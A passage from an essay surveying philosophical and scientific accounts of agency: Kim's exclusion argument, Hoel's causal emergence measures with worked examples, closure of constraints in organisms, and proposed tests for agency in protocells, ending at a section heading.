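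Even if one accepts the amendment, it gives choices little independence. Baumgartner shows that the decision directly causes only the first physical event outside its own basis, here the signal to the motor cortex. From there, the decision influences later events through the same physical chain as the brain state does.

### A model with two sets of laws

Ohmura and colleagues also reject Woodward's amendment. They require that a higher-level cause come before its effect and that one be able to change the cause without directly changing the lower level. Their *dual-laws model* is meant to satisfy both requirements.

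Ohmura and colleagues first prove that an ordinary coarse description can't do so. Let $x$ stand for physical quantities such as the strengths of connections between neurons, $v$ for other things that affect them, and $X = b(x)$ for higher-level features that $x$ determines. Suppose the physical law seems to depend on $X$. Leaving out some details, and writing a prime for the value at the next step, it has the form

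$$(x', v') = p(x, v, X).$$

Replacing $X$ with $b(x)$ gives a law that contains only $x$ and $v$, so Ohmura and colleagues conclude that $X$ is an epiphenomenon. Their argument is close to an algebraic version of Kim's, and it applies just as widely. They acknowledge that cells respond to coarse quantities such as temperature and acidity, but don't regard these as higher-level causes in their sense.

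They avoid the result by adding something at the higher level that $x$ does not determine. In their model, the higher-level features are functions, which turn inputs into outputs as a neural network does. A list of index numbers, $c$, says how to combine the functions into an equation. The system calculates the error, meaning the difference between the two sides of the equation for the current input $d$, and feedback adjusts $x$ to reduce it. The list changes by a law of its own, $P$, with its own time steps:

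$$(x', v', d') = p(x, v, e), \qquad (c', w') = P(c, w).$$

Here $e$ is the error, which depends on the list, the functions and the input, and $w$ is whatever else influences the list. The law $P$ plays the role of the "I" that starts an action, and changes in the list correspond to changes in beliefs and desires.

Suppose, for example, that one function doubles its input and the other adds $k$, where $k$ is a physical quantity that feedback can adjust. The input is 3. At first, the list specifies that the order of the functions should make no difference, so the equation is $2(3 + k) = 2 \cdot 3 + k$. The two sides differ by $k$, and feedback brings $k$ to 0. Then the list changes, and the new equation requires the two functions to give the same output, $2 \cdot 3 = 3 + k$. Because $k$ is still 0, the error jumps from 0 to 3, and feedback then raises $k$ to 3. The list changed before $k$ did,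 and the change did not directly alter $k$, as Ohmura and colleagues require.

However, $x$ is only part of the physical system. In a brain or a computer, some physical state $z$ has to store the list. The list supervenes on $x$ and $z$ together, though not on $x$ alone. If everything that influences the list is physical too, one can replace the list with $z$, just as Ohmura and colleagues replaced $X$ with $b(x)$. The result is a single physical law that doesn't include the list, so by their own definition the list is an epiphenomenon. Baumgartner's problem also returns, because nobody can change the list while holding $z$ fixed.

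If instead no physical state determines the list, the replacement is impossible, but $k$ rises from 0 to 3 partly because of something non-physical. That would violate the causal closure of the physical world, which Ohmura and colleagues say their model preserves.

They accuse Kim of confusing the closure of the physical world with the closure of a single level. The two do differ, since the variables in $x$ may not be enough to predict their own future even in a wholly physical world. But Kim needs only the closure of the physical world, because his third premise is that the movement has some sufficient physical cause, which may include $z$.

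The exclusion argument therefore still applies to the model. On List and Menzies' defence, the list could still count as a cause, because changing it changes $k$ regardless of which hardware stores the list. But that defence doesn't require the higher level to have laws of its own.

The model also seems too broad as an account of agency. A timer that switched between the two equations every day at noon would satisfy the formulas, with the timer as the "I". Ohmura and colleagues admit that it is not yet clear how such a system would determine meaningful goals for itself.

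### A cause is not yet an agent

If the interventionists are right, the thrower's choice can be a cause of the splash even though her brain state was sufficient for it. That would remove an objection to every account that treats agency as causation at a higher level. (Whether a whole can also act on its own parts, which Mossio and colleagues discuss, is a separate question, as is whether one can measure a higher level's causal contribution in bits.)

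But the chip's redness is a cause for the same reason the thrower's choice is, and the chip is not an agent. A thermostat's setting is also a higher-level cause, because it affects the room's temperature whether a dial or a computer stores it.

Being caused by an intention is also not enough to make a movement an action. Davidson's climber loses his grip because his intention to let go unnerves him. Suppose he would have lost his grip however his brain had realised the intention, and would have held on without it. The intention then meets both of List and Menzies' conditions for causing him to lose his grip, but losing his grip is not an action.

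Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, treats the two problems separately. He answers the charge that mental states do nothing by defending large-scale and meaningful causes in the brain. He then uses a different framework, with eight criteria based on thermodynamics and systems biology, to explain how an organism can be the source of its own actions. List and Menzies don't need such criteria because they assume the monkey is an agent and ask only whether its intention moved its arm.

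## Measuring whether a higher level has causes of its own

Even if a choice can cause a splash, it is unclear how much a description in terms of choices adds to one in terms of neurons. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks this can be calculated. In 2013 he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that causal relationships are sometimes stronger in a coarse description than in a detailed description of the same system. They called this *causal emergence*, which Hoel developed further in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2016).

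### From half a bit to one bit

Their measure, *effective information*, comes from an imaginary experiment. The experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often, lets it run for one step, and records the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the resulting state carries about the state the experimenter set:

$$\text{EI} = H(E) - H(E \mid C).$$

$H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the next state when the setting is unknown, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty left once the setting is known. Empowerment is similar, but it uses the mix of inputs that gives the most information, whereas effective information always uses an equal mix.

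One of Hoel's examples has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, each with probability 1/7. The eighth state is permanent. The calculation has three steps:

- Setting all eight states equally often makes all eight next states equally likely (for each of the first seven, $\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{7} = \tfrac{1}{8}$). So $H(E) = \log_2 8 = 3$ bits.
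- After a setting among the first seven, $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits of uncertainty remain. After the eighth, none remains. The average is $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 2.81 \approx 2.46$ bits.
- Effective information is therefore $3 - 2.46 \approx 0.54$ bits.

Grouping the first seven states into one gives a coarse system with two states, each certain to persist. Uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit when the setting is unknown and 0 bits when it is known, so effective information rises to 1 bit. In the original theory, the grouping with the highest effective information is the level at which the system's causal structure is clearest.

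### Agents as a case of causal emergence

Hoel applied this idea to agents in his essay *Agent Above, Atom Below*. He argued that agents, with their intentions and goals, causally emerge from the physics beneath them, and that a causal model of an agent in terms of atoms will always fit badly. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he described causal emergence as "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real".

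Two features of agents support the argument. First, they keep replacing their parts. A causal relationship between particular atoms in a person's body soon stops holding, but the relationship between her thirst and her drinking can last for decades. Second, purposeful behaviour can reach the same end by different routes. If the kitchen tap is broken, a thirsty person will try the bathroom tap, so "thirsty" may predict "drinks soon" better than any exact arrangement of her atoms predicts the next arrangement. In an online discussion of the essay, Hoel suggested that being self-maintaining and goal-directed primes a system for causal emergence.

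If he is right, agents should score well, but a good score doesn't make something an agent. The eight-state system shows causal emergence, although it pursues no goal and nothing in it maintains anything.

### Where the extra information comes from

The next state in that system shows only whether the experimenter chose the eighth state. How informative this is depends on how often she chooses it. She does so one time in eight in the detailed experiment, which gives 0.54 bits, and half the time in the coarse experiment, which gives 1 bit.

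The detailed description also scores 1 bit if she chooses the eighth state half the time and splits the remaining trials among the other seven. If she chooses it one time in eight at both levels, both score 0.54 bits. So the score rose because the mix of interventions changed.

Grouping states can never raise a system's capacity, the quantity empowerment uses. An experimenter can carry out any coarse intervention by choosing a detailed state at random from the group, and merging the outcomes cannot add information. Hoel aptly compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code on a noisy telephone line. Such a code helps the sender use the line's existing capacity but does not increase it.

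The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was an early critic in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, and Hoel lists him among those who objected to the uniform mix of interventions. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. If a switch has been on for as long as anyone has watched it, the record cannot show what turning it off would do. This is a reason to try both positions instead of using the mix of states that occurs naturally, but it doesn't require trying them equally often.

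Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, makes a related objection. As with choices and brain states, every intervention on a coarse state is also an intervention on a detailed one. He concludes that the higher level provides better explanations and predictions but no new causal powers, because only the description has changed. He still thinks the measure is useful, since it can show objectively which description captures a system's regularities most efficiently. That may be enough for someone who, like Woodward, understands causes in terms of what interventions would change, but it won't satisfy someone who expects a higher-level cause to do something its physical basis does not.

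### What grouping can hide

A higher score can also mean losing useful causal knowledge. Suppose that a cat is always indoors, outdoors or lost. If it is indoors, it is equally likely to be indoors or outdoors an hour later. If it is outdoors, it has a 40 percent chance of being indoors an hour later, a 40 percent chance of being outdoors and a 20 percent chance of being lost. If it is lost, it stays lost.

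This description has 0.73 bits of effective information. Grouping "indoors" and "outdoors" together as "not lost" raises the score to 0.76 bits, so the coarser description is better by the original theory's measure. But it gives any cat that isn't lost a 10 percent risk of getting lost in the next hour, which is the average of 0 and 20 percent. It omits the fact that would help the owner most, that the cat is at risk only when it is outdoors.

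The average is also arbitrary because it is calculated as if setting the cat to "not lost" meant putting it indoors half the time and outdoors half the time, whatever the owner actually does. Total cholesterol has the same problem.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that the original theory maximises effective information without counting any mismatch this creates between levels. Some later versions also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy.

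### Hoel's revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with a measure built from two more basic quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect when one of the other possible causes is present instead. Hoel's more general versions are *determinism*, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and *degeneracy*, which is high when many states lead to the same successors.

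The new score is determinism minus degeneracy. This equals effective information divided by $\log_2 n$, the maximum for a description with $n$ states. The eight-state description scores $0.54 / 3 \approx 0.18$ and the two-state description scores $1 / 1 = 1$. The gain of 0.82 is the degree of causal emergence.

Hoel still recommends a uniform mix at each level but says that causal emergence no longer depends on it. The example supports this. If the experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight at both levels, the coarse description scores 0.54 and the detailed one still scores 0.18. But both descriptions carry the same 0.54 bits, and the coarse one scores higher only because its maximum is 1 bit instead of 3. The new score is therefore useful for showing that a description contains little noise for its size, but it doesn't show that the coarse level adds any influence.

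The revised theory handles the cat example better. Hoel now discards any grouping whose predictions differ from those of the detailed description at any point in the next five steps, from any starting state. "Not lost" fails this test because it assigns a 10 percent risk to a cat that is safely indoors. But the test can also exclude useful higher-level descriptions, which are often only approximately right. A description of people in terms of beliefs and desires would almost certainly fail it, and Hoel mentions relaxing it for large systems.

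In the original theory, only one level counted and the detailed level could be excluded altogether, which reversed the exclusion argument. In the new one, several levels can contribute. Hoel starts from the detailed description, merges states step by step, and assigns each new level the gain it adds. If we merge the seven random states one at a time into a growing group, the total gain is 0.82, of which the last of the six steps adds 0.42. Hoel calls a system *top-heavy* when the coarsest levels contribute most. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method from a single sequence of groupings to a system's full multiscale structure.

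In *Now published*, a post announcing the theory, Hoel suggests that free will requires a top-heavy system, in which a person's psychological states contribute more than her cells or molecules. He presents this only as a necessary condition. It could not be sufficient, since the eight-state system is also top-heavy, with over half of its gain coming from its coarsest level.

### Levels that need no help from below

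Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask a different question. They start from the observation that a program adding two numbers gives a result that depends on the numbers and not on the state of each electron in the computer. They want to know when a level in a natural system is similarly self-contained, and define three kinds of *closure*:

- A level has *informational closure* if its own history predicts its future as well as the detailed history does.
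- A level has *causal closure* if the differences that matter to its future are all visible at that level. To test this, Rosas and colleagues group together all detailed histories that give the same chances for the coarse future. They then do the same with the coarse histories, and check whether the two sets of groups match.
- A level has *computational closure* if the simplest machine that reproduces its behaviour is a simplified version of the simplest machine that reproduces the detailed behaviour.

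Their smallest example has three detailed states, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a lens that merges $a$ and $b$. The coarse level is closed in the first two senses only if

$$p(c \mid a) = p(c \mid b),$$

so that it makes no difference to the coarse future which of the two merged states the system was in. The cat fails this condition, because its chance of getting lost is 0 from indoors and 20 percent from outdoors. If it is equally likely to be in either place, finding out which adds about 0.11 bits of information about whether it will be lost an hour later. But if somebody left the front door open and the risk indoors rose to 20 percent as well, finding out would add nothing, and "lost or not lost" would be a closed level.

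Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always go together. Their notion of a cause is itself based on prediction, which partly explains why the two kinds of closure coincide even though prediction is usually easier than finding causes. They warn that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description leaves nothing out, or if its probabilities would stay the same under intervention.

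When the lens looks only at the present state, a causally closed level is also computationally closed. The reverse does not hold. Imagine a display that shows red or blue, with a mechanism inside that always chooses the next colour at random one step ahead. Someone who watches only the display sees the equivalent of a series of coin tosses. The simplest machine that reproduces these has a single state, and one can simplify any machine that far, so the display is computationally closed. But someone who looks inside knows the next colour for certain, which is a full bit more than the display reveals. The display is therefore neither informationally nor causally closed. (This example has the same structure as a four-state system that Rosas and colleagues use.)

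Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarse description is accurate, not that it contributes anything. For example, merging all of a system's states into one gives a perfectly closed level with no content. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that a part of a system that is pure random noise satisfies informational and causal closure even though nothing in its past affects its future. They deal with such cases by comparing the machines, since noise and the merged state each need a machine with only one state.

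### Rules imposed from above

Both approaches look for coarse variables that summarise the detailed states well. In *A Simple Hierarchical Causality Primer*, Gebbie (2026) argues that summarising detailed states does not by itself make a variable a cause, and he distinguishes three things that he thinks people often confuse. *Aggregation* groups detailed states into coarse ones. *Dynamics* is how states change within a level. A *constraint* from above is a limit that something at a higher level places on how the lower level can change. He also lets each level update at its own rate, so a regulator might review a market once for every two trades.

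Gebbie's main proposition is that two detailed states can look the same after aggregation and still differ causally, because a constraint may affect them differently. His worked example has four components, arranged in two pairs, that can each be on or off. If one pair is pictured as two lamps, the higher level records only how many are on. At each step, a randomly selected component may switch, but the higher level imposes the rule that when exactly one lamp is on, only the left lamp can change.

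If only the left lamp is on, the next change turns it off. If only the right lamp is on, the next change turns on the left one as well. The count is 1 in both cases, but it can only fall in the first and only rise in the second. Without the rule, it could rise or fall from either state, with the same probabilities in both. In Rosas and colleagues' terms, the count is a closed level only without the rule.

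Gebbie calls the proposition "somewhat trite and tautological", and its value depends on how good his definition of a causal difference is. He counts two states as causally equivalent only if the constraint allows them the same probabilities for the next *detailed* state. On that definition, the two lamp states differ even without the rule, because each is most likely to stay as it is. Comparing the probabilities for the next count instead, as the closure test does, would show more clearly what the rule changes.

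It is also unclear in what sense the rule comes from a higher level. One could write it into the table of transition probabilities for the individual lamps, and nobody reading the table could tell where it came from. Gebbie would probably not object, since he says that a constraint always works through some *interface*, such as a signal, an incentive or a regulation, and is not an extra force. His scheme, which he calls a modelling grammar, does not measure how strong a constraint is, but unlike the other two approaches it represents the valve, contract or regulator that lets a coarse variable affect the parts beneath it.

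### Would a gas count as an agent?

Nobody thinks a gas in a box is an agent, so it is a good test of what these methods detect. Hoel uses a similar case. He argues that a room's temperature, not the exact state of every particle, explains why a thermostat reads 20 degrees, because many other arrangements of the particles would have given the same reading.

Rosas and colleagues work through a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with some fixed probability. At a given temperature and volume, the pressure in the left chamber is roughly proportional to the number of molecules there, so that number can stand in for the pressure. Suppose there are four molecules, three of them on the left, and the chosen molecule always moves. The number on the left then falls to two with probability 3/4 and rises to four with probability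 1/4, whichever three molecules are there. The pressure is therefore closed in all three senses.

Hoel's scores for the same gas depend on how readily the molecules move:

| Description | EI if the selected molecule always moves (bits) | Revised score | EI if it moves half the time (bits) | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of each molecule (16 states) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Number on the left (5 states) | 1.47 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

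On the original measure, describing the gas by its pressure never scores higher than the detailed description. On the revised measure, it scores higher if the molecules always move, but not if they stay put half the time. The result therefore depends on how easily molecules pass through an opening, which has nothing to do with whether a gas is an agent.

The result also depends on how much randomness the model contains. If the model followed every molecule exactly, under deterministic and reversible laws, each detailed state would lead with certainty to a different next state. The detailed description would then have the highest possible score, and a description in terms of pressure could not improve on it. But the same would be true of a person made of particles that obeyed such laws. Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears under these conditions, but replies that most scientific models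 are far from meeting them. He adds that a model without any outside uncertainty would have to include the whole universe, leaving nobody outside to intervene. This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a tool for working scientists, but it doesn't give them a way to distinguish the person from the gas.

*Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that Brennan Klein and colleagues also applied the measure to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This may reveal something about how evolution organises cells, but it does not show that single-celled organisms are lesser agents.

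In Gebbie's scheme, the molecules are "agents" only because he uses the word for any local component with a state, including a point in a lattice. The pressure is just an aggregate until something makes it restrict the molecules. A safety valve on a pressure cooker does this by letting steam escape only when the pressure is high enough. The valve would presumably count as fixed-goal control, one of Gebbie's five kinds of influence from above. But a valve is no more an agent than a thermostat is, so the scheme can identify control without showing that agency is present.

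Requiring closure may also exclude some agents. A hungry person is still an agent, but her beliefs and desires do not form a closed level if low blood sugar can change what she decides without first changing what she believes or wants.

Closure may matter more in the things agents act on. Rosas and colleagues point out that setting the momentum of one particular molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, but warming the whole glass is easy. If a level is causally closed, someone who can set only its coarse variables has as much control over that level's future as someone who could set every detail. A cook can therefore rely on the water's temperature without knowing how any single molecule is moving.

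## Agency as an organisation that maintains itself

Some philosophers and biologists think that agency depends on whether a system makes the physical structure it relies on. A living cell makes its own membrane and most of the machinery inside it, whereas a gas does not make the box that holds it, even though its pressure can be a cause.

### From Kant to the work-constraint cycle

*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) traces the idea to Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant held that an organism has a purpose of its own because its parts produce and maintain one another and the whole. For him, a knife has only the purpose its maker or user gives it, and ordinary physical things have none. He had trouble reconciling this view of organisms with a science that explains things by purposeless laws and external causes.

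In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Claude Bernard observed that organisms keep their internal conditions steady while conditions outside change. Engineers later explained such stability with feedback loops, but thermostats have those too. The psychologist Jean Piaget came closer in 1967. He argued that an organism is open, because matter and energy constantly flow through it, but also closed, because its parts keep regenerating one another. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea under the name *autopoiesis*, or self-making. (They denied that self-making systems have goals, which Mossio and Bich consider a mistake.)

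These accounts left it unclear exactly what has to be closed. In the water cycle, rain fills rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water from the lakes forms clouds that bring more rain. The parts regenerate one another, but few people would call the cycle an organism.

In the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's terms, when an enzyme turns one chemical into another, the starting chemical is the *material cause* of the product and the enzyme is the *efficient cause*. The reaction consumes the starting chemical but not the enzyme. Rosen proposed in 1991 that a material system is an organism if and only if it is *closed to efficient causation*, meaning it produces all of its own efficient causes. It may take in food from outside, but it must make its own enzymes. Mossio and Bich largely agree, but find it hard to tell from Rosen's abstract definition what counts as an efficient cause in a real organism.

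Stuart Kauffman added energy to the account in about 2000. Hot gas does useful work only if something directs its expansion, as the cylinder and piston of an engine do. An engineer has to build the cylinder and piston, whereas a cell uses some of its work to build and repair the structures, or constraints, that direct its energy. Kauffman called this a *work-constraint cycle*. This idea does not specify how an organism's many constraints must be related.

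### Constraint, dependence and closure

Montévil and Mossio answer that question in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* with definitions of constraint, dependence and closure. Suppose some process turns $A$ into $B$. Then $C$ is a *constraint* on that process at a time scale $\tau$ if it meets two conditions:

- The process goes differently under the influence of $C$ than it would without it.
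- The features of $C$ that make this difference stay the same through the process, over the time $\tau$.

They write this as $A \xrightarrow{C} B\ (\tau)$.

An enzyme meets both conditions over the time a reaction takes, because it speeds the reaction up and comes out unchanged. Over a shorter time it changes as it binds to the chemicals it acts on, and over a longer time it decays. So an enzyme is a constraint only for a particular process and time scale.

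By this definition, a constraint passes no matter or energy to the process. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart fits the definition, even though it seems to give energy to the blood. They say the energy comes from chemicals that each beat consumes in the heart's muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's structure, which directs that energy into the blood and is almost the same after a beat as before.

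Constraints wear out, so something has to replace or repair them. $C_1$ *depends* on $C_2$ if $C_2$ constrains a process that produces the features $C_1$ needs for its own work:

$$A_2 \xrightarrow{C_2} C_1\ (\tau_2), \qquad A_1 \xrightarrow{C_1} B_1\ (\tau_1).$$

$C_1$ appears twice because it is a product on one time scale and a constraint on another. For example, a ribosome builds an enzyme by following the sequence of a strand of messenger RNA. Both the ribosome and the strand survive the process, so they are constraints on the enzyme's production, and the enzyme depends on them. The finished enzyme is then a constraint on other reactions.

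The dependence is *direct* if the step that $C_2$ constrains is the last step in producing at least one important feature of $C_1$. In animal cells, other proteins finish shaping an enzyme after the ribosome has built it. The enzyme's shape therefore depends only indirectly on the messenger RNA, but the number of copies depends on it directly.

A set of constraints has *closure* if:

- each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other;
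- at least one other constraint in the set depends on it;
- there is no way to split the set into two closed sets.

For example, the enzyme RNA polymerase copies a bacterium's genes into messenger RNA, and ribosomes use some of that RNA to make more polymerase. The polymerase and the RNA depend on each other, so together they meet the conditions. But Montévil and Mossio would not call this pair a closed system, because it belongs to a larger closed set that includes the ribosomes and the membrane. They call only the largest such set in the available description a closed system, which also gives them a way to draw an organism's boundary.

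An organism can have closure and still depend on things outside it. In an abstract example of five constraints, $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ form the closed set. $C_1$ is outside the set because it depends on another constraint but maintains none. $C_5$ is also outside, because it helps to maintain another constraint but depends on none of them. A hermit crab's shell is like $C_5$, since it protects the crab but the crab did not make it.

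The water cycle fails the test. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, as $A$ turns into $B$, and the slope of the land is one of the constraints on them. Rivers carve their beds, but Mossio and Bich argue that the cycle would continue even if they didn't.

### Fast and slow parts

Each constraint in a closed set has two time scales, one on which it acts, $\tau_s$, and one on which other constraints help to produce it, $\tau_d$. These must differ because a constraint has to stay unchanged on the time scale on which it acts. Montévil and Mossio conclude that in any closed set, at least one constraint acts more slowly than the process that produces it, and at least one acts faster.

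A simple loop shows why. The time scale on which one constraint forms is the time scale on which its producer acts. Going round the loop therefore counts each time scale once as $\tau_s$ and once as $\tau_d$, so

$$\sum_i \big(\tau_s(C_i) - \tau_d(C_i)\big) = 0.$$

If none of the differences is zero, some must be positive and others negative. Suppose $X$ acts over a second, $Y$ over a minute and $Z$ over an hour, and that $Y$ helps to produce $X$, $Z$ helps to produce $Y$, and $X$ helps to produce $Z$. Then $X$ and $Y$ act faster than the processes that produce them. $Z$ acts more slowly than the process that renews it, and has to hold steady for an hour while that process acts over a second.

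Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone to harden, is a real case like $Z$. Cells make it much faster than bone hardens, so they have to supply it steadily. An organism therefore has to coordinate processes that run at very different speeds. A snapshot cannot show closure, because some of the dependence appears only over hours or years.

### Why a closed organisation may not act

These definitions describe how something lasts, which is part of *agenthood*, but they don't require it to act on its surroundings. Montévil and Mossio do not present closure as sufficient for agency, and they don't consider it sufficient even for being an organism. A patient on a ventilator still makes her own enzymes and membranes, but the machine regulates her exchange with the air.

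Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions for agency in 2009. Barandiaran restated them in 2025 as jointly necessary and sufficient:

- *Individuality.* There is a distinct system that can be the one acting.
- *Causal asymmetry.* The system is the source of its interaction with the environment. Someone who jumps meets this condition, but someone whom the wind knocks over does not.
- *Normativity.* The interaction follows a goal or norm of the system's own. A Parkinson's tremor fails this condition.

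Closure can help explain individuality, because it picks out the parts that sustain one another, and normativity, because those parts can fail to do so. It does not address causal asymmetry.

Barandiaran thinks systems meeting all three conditions probably began with chemistry. In the currents of a heated liquid, every molecule contributes to the pattern in much the same way, so there are no parts with different roles. But in a network of chemical reactions, molecules of different shapes can do different things. If a molecule that forms by chance speeds up the reactions that produce it, more of it will form, and the network gains a new part.

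### A protocell in three reactions

Barandiaran's simplest example is a *protocell*, a hypothetical forerunner of living cells. It runs on three reactions:

$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A.$$

$F$ is food from outside, $W$ is waste, and $M$ is a molecule that forms membrane. Starting with one molecule of $A$, the first reaction gives $B$ and one molecule of waste. $B$ then becomes $C$ and one membrane molecule. Finally, $C$ combines with food to give two molecules of $A$. The net effect of one turn is

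$$F \to A + W + M.$$

Each food molecule therefore supplies the material for one new $A$, one membrane molecule and one molecule of waste.

The membrane molecules assemble by themselves into a closed boundary around the reactions. This boundary keeps $A$, $B$ and $C$ together and slows the passage of food and waste. The reactions therefore produce the boundary that keeps them going, which is how the protocell meets the individuality condition.

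The same arrangement determines what counts as going wrong. Suppose the membrane loses ten molecules a minute. The second reaction must then run ten times a minute to replace them. Since each turn of the cycle uses one food molecule, at least ten food molecules must enter every minute. If fewer enter, the cycle runs down and the membrane falls apart. If food enters too fast, the protocell may burst.

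Barandiaran calls these requirements norms because the parts can fail to meet them. A bursting protocell still follows the laws of physics, but its membrane has failed to do what the rest of the protocell needed, and nobody outside had to assign the membrane that role.

It is harder to say where action begins. Barandiaran's minimal candidate for action is the membrane's control of what enters and leaves, but the three reactions include no such control. If the membrane has pores of fixed size and the concentration of food outside doubles, roughly twice as much food enters. The membrane limits the flow, but the environment determines how the flow changes. A protocell like this has a boundary and norms, but it isn't clearly the source of the exchange.

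Now suppose the pores narrow as food builds up inside. When the concentration outside doubles, the pores close halfway and the intake stays at ten molecules a minute. This fits an idea that Barandiaran takes from the philosopher Denis Walsh, that a goal-directed system changes what it does as circumstances change so that it still reaches its goal.

The valve on a pressure cooker also adjusts a flow. On Barandiaran's view, the protocell differs because it makes its own pores and needs to control the flow to survive.

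Barandiaran considers movement a clearer case of action. If the protocell's chemistry propels it towards places with more food, it is acting, and it has a reason to act because it needs to eat. He does not attribute intentions to it.

### Agency as anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, set a higher standard for agency. They worry that many accounts, including the 2009 account by Barandiaran and his colleagues, count anything as an agent if it reliably keeps itself stable, even a flame or a thermostat. This criticism is unfair to the 2009 account, which requires the norms to come from the system itself. But it raises the question of whether keeping within survivable limits is enough for agency.

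In the paper, published in June, they separate four conditions. They reserve "agency" for one of them, so they use the word more narrowly than most of the other authors. The protocell examples in this table are illustrations, not theirs:

| Condition | What it requires | Example in a protocell |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system makes and maintains the constraints it needs, using matter and energy from outside | The reactions and the membrane keep each other going |
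| Goal-directedness | It responds to disturbances in ways that favour its survival | The pores narrow when too much food has built up inside |
| Agency | It adjusts its exchange with the environment in light of what may happen | The pores narrow when a chemical appears that usually precedes a surge of food |
| Open-endedness | It can change what it senses, what it can do or what it needs | A new kind of pore responds to something that previously made no difference |

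López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that these are not stages that every system passes through in order. For instance, a virus can reproduce and evolve without autonomy, because its host supplies the machinery.

To show that some of the conditions can hold without others, they start from a model of the cell that the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr developed from Rosen's work. In this model the cell makes components and assembles them into the machinery that makes more components. They add a chain in which outside signals produce internal signals, which produce responses. Then they remove parts of the model one at a time. Without the chain from signal to response, the organisation is still closed, and they still call it autonomous, but it cannot adjust its exchange with the environment. They conclude that closure is the basis on which agency develops but is not itself agency.

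This shows that the two are different in the model, but a real cell may still need such adjustment to survive for long. A cell that couldn't control what crossed its membrane might soon burst or starve, so in practice nearly all the organisations that last may have some agency.

They also give each process in the model its own time scale and translate the result into a network of probabilities. How the cell senses a signal then depends on the signal and on machinery the cell built earlier, so its past matters. But the shape of a riverbed also depends on past floods, and a riverbed does not anticipate anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that dependence on the past is not enough for agency. An agent must itself produce and maintain the internal structure that prepares it for the future, and must be able to revise that structure.

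The line between goal-directedness and agency is still blurred. The pores narrow when food builds up, which prevents a later burst. A bacterium likewise uses a present difference in sugar to swim towards food it has not yet met. Almost any useful response relies on some present sign of what is coming. A warning chemical gives an earlier sign, but that seems to be a difference of degree.

### How one might test for it

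López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a six-step procedure for testing whether a system has closure:

1. State what is to be explained, the time scale, the supposed boundary and which variables measure viability.
2. Separate the lasting constraints from the faster processes they direct.
3. Draw a graph of which parts produce, repair or regulate which others, including whatever comes from outside.
4. Disturb each supposed constraint and check that the effects are those the graph predicts, with controls for general damage.
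5. Remove or block a constraint and see whether the system restores it without outside help.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries, disturbances and time scales.

They then suggest several measures of agency. One concerns what they call *interpreters*, parts that connect a signal to a response, such as a receptor in a cell's membrane. The *semantic closure index* is the weighted share of these that the system maintains itself:

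$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, a_i\, b_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

$W_i$ is the importance of interpreter $i$ to the system's viability. $a_i$ is 1 if the system makes or maintains the interpreter itself, and $b_i$ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link from signal to response. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose a cell relies on two working receptors, one three times as important as the other. If the cell makes the more important one and an experimenter supplies the other, the cell's score is 0.75.

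Another measure averages how much sensing helps predict later action and how much action helps predict later sensing, given the system's internal state and viability. An engineered controller could score highly on this, so López-Díaz and Gershenson use it only alongside the other measures.

López-Díaz and Gershenson's measure of anticipation has two required parts. The first is how much better researchers can predict the system's future viability when they know its internal state in addition to its surroundings and immediate reactions. The second is how much the system's useful behaviour declines when they disrupt that internal state. In the protocell, a molecule that accumulates after the warning chemical appears might improve the prediction. But if removing it did no more harm than equally severe damage elsewhere, the molecule would only be a sign of what was coming, not part of how the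 protocell prepared for it.

The slime mould *Physarum* is a real test case. It coordinates its movements without a nervous system, possibly through waves of calcium. Researchers could disrupt the waves while leaving the food in place, and see whether the slime mould became worse at reaching it. By contrast, López-Díaz and Gershenson expect plastic-like vesicles that grow and reproduce in the laboratory to score poorly on semantic closure and anticipation. They say that their measures are too permissive if the vesicles turn out to be strong agents.

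These are predictions, and the paper calls the programme preliminary and lists other results that would count against them, such as finding that supposedly strong agents only adjust settings within a fixed arrangement of sensors and responses. Requiring more than this would be a demanding standard for bacteria, which constantly adjust their sensitivity to sugar but may rarely acquire new ways of sensing it.

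Their criteria do not depend on what a system is made of. A language model on its own does not meet them because it does not make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or its standards of success. They allow that a model could become part of a larger system that did these things, and the larger system would then be the candidate for agency. Barandiaran likewise notes that robots need people to design and maintain them, so he does not start from robots when explaining agency.

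### Does closure include too much?

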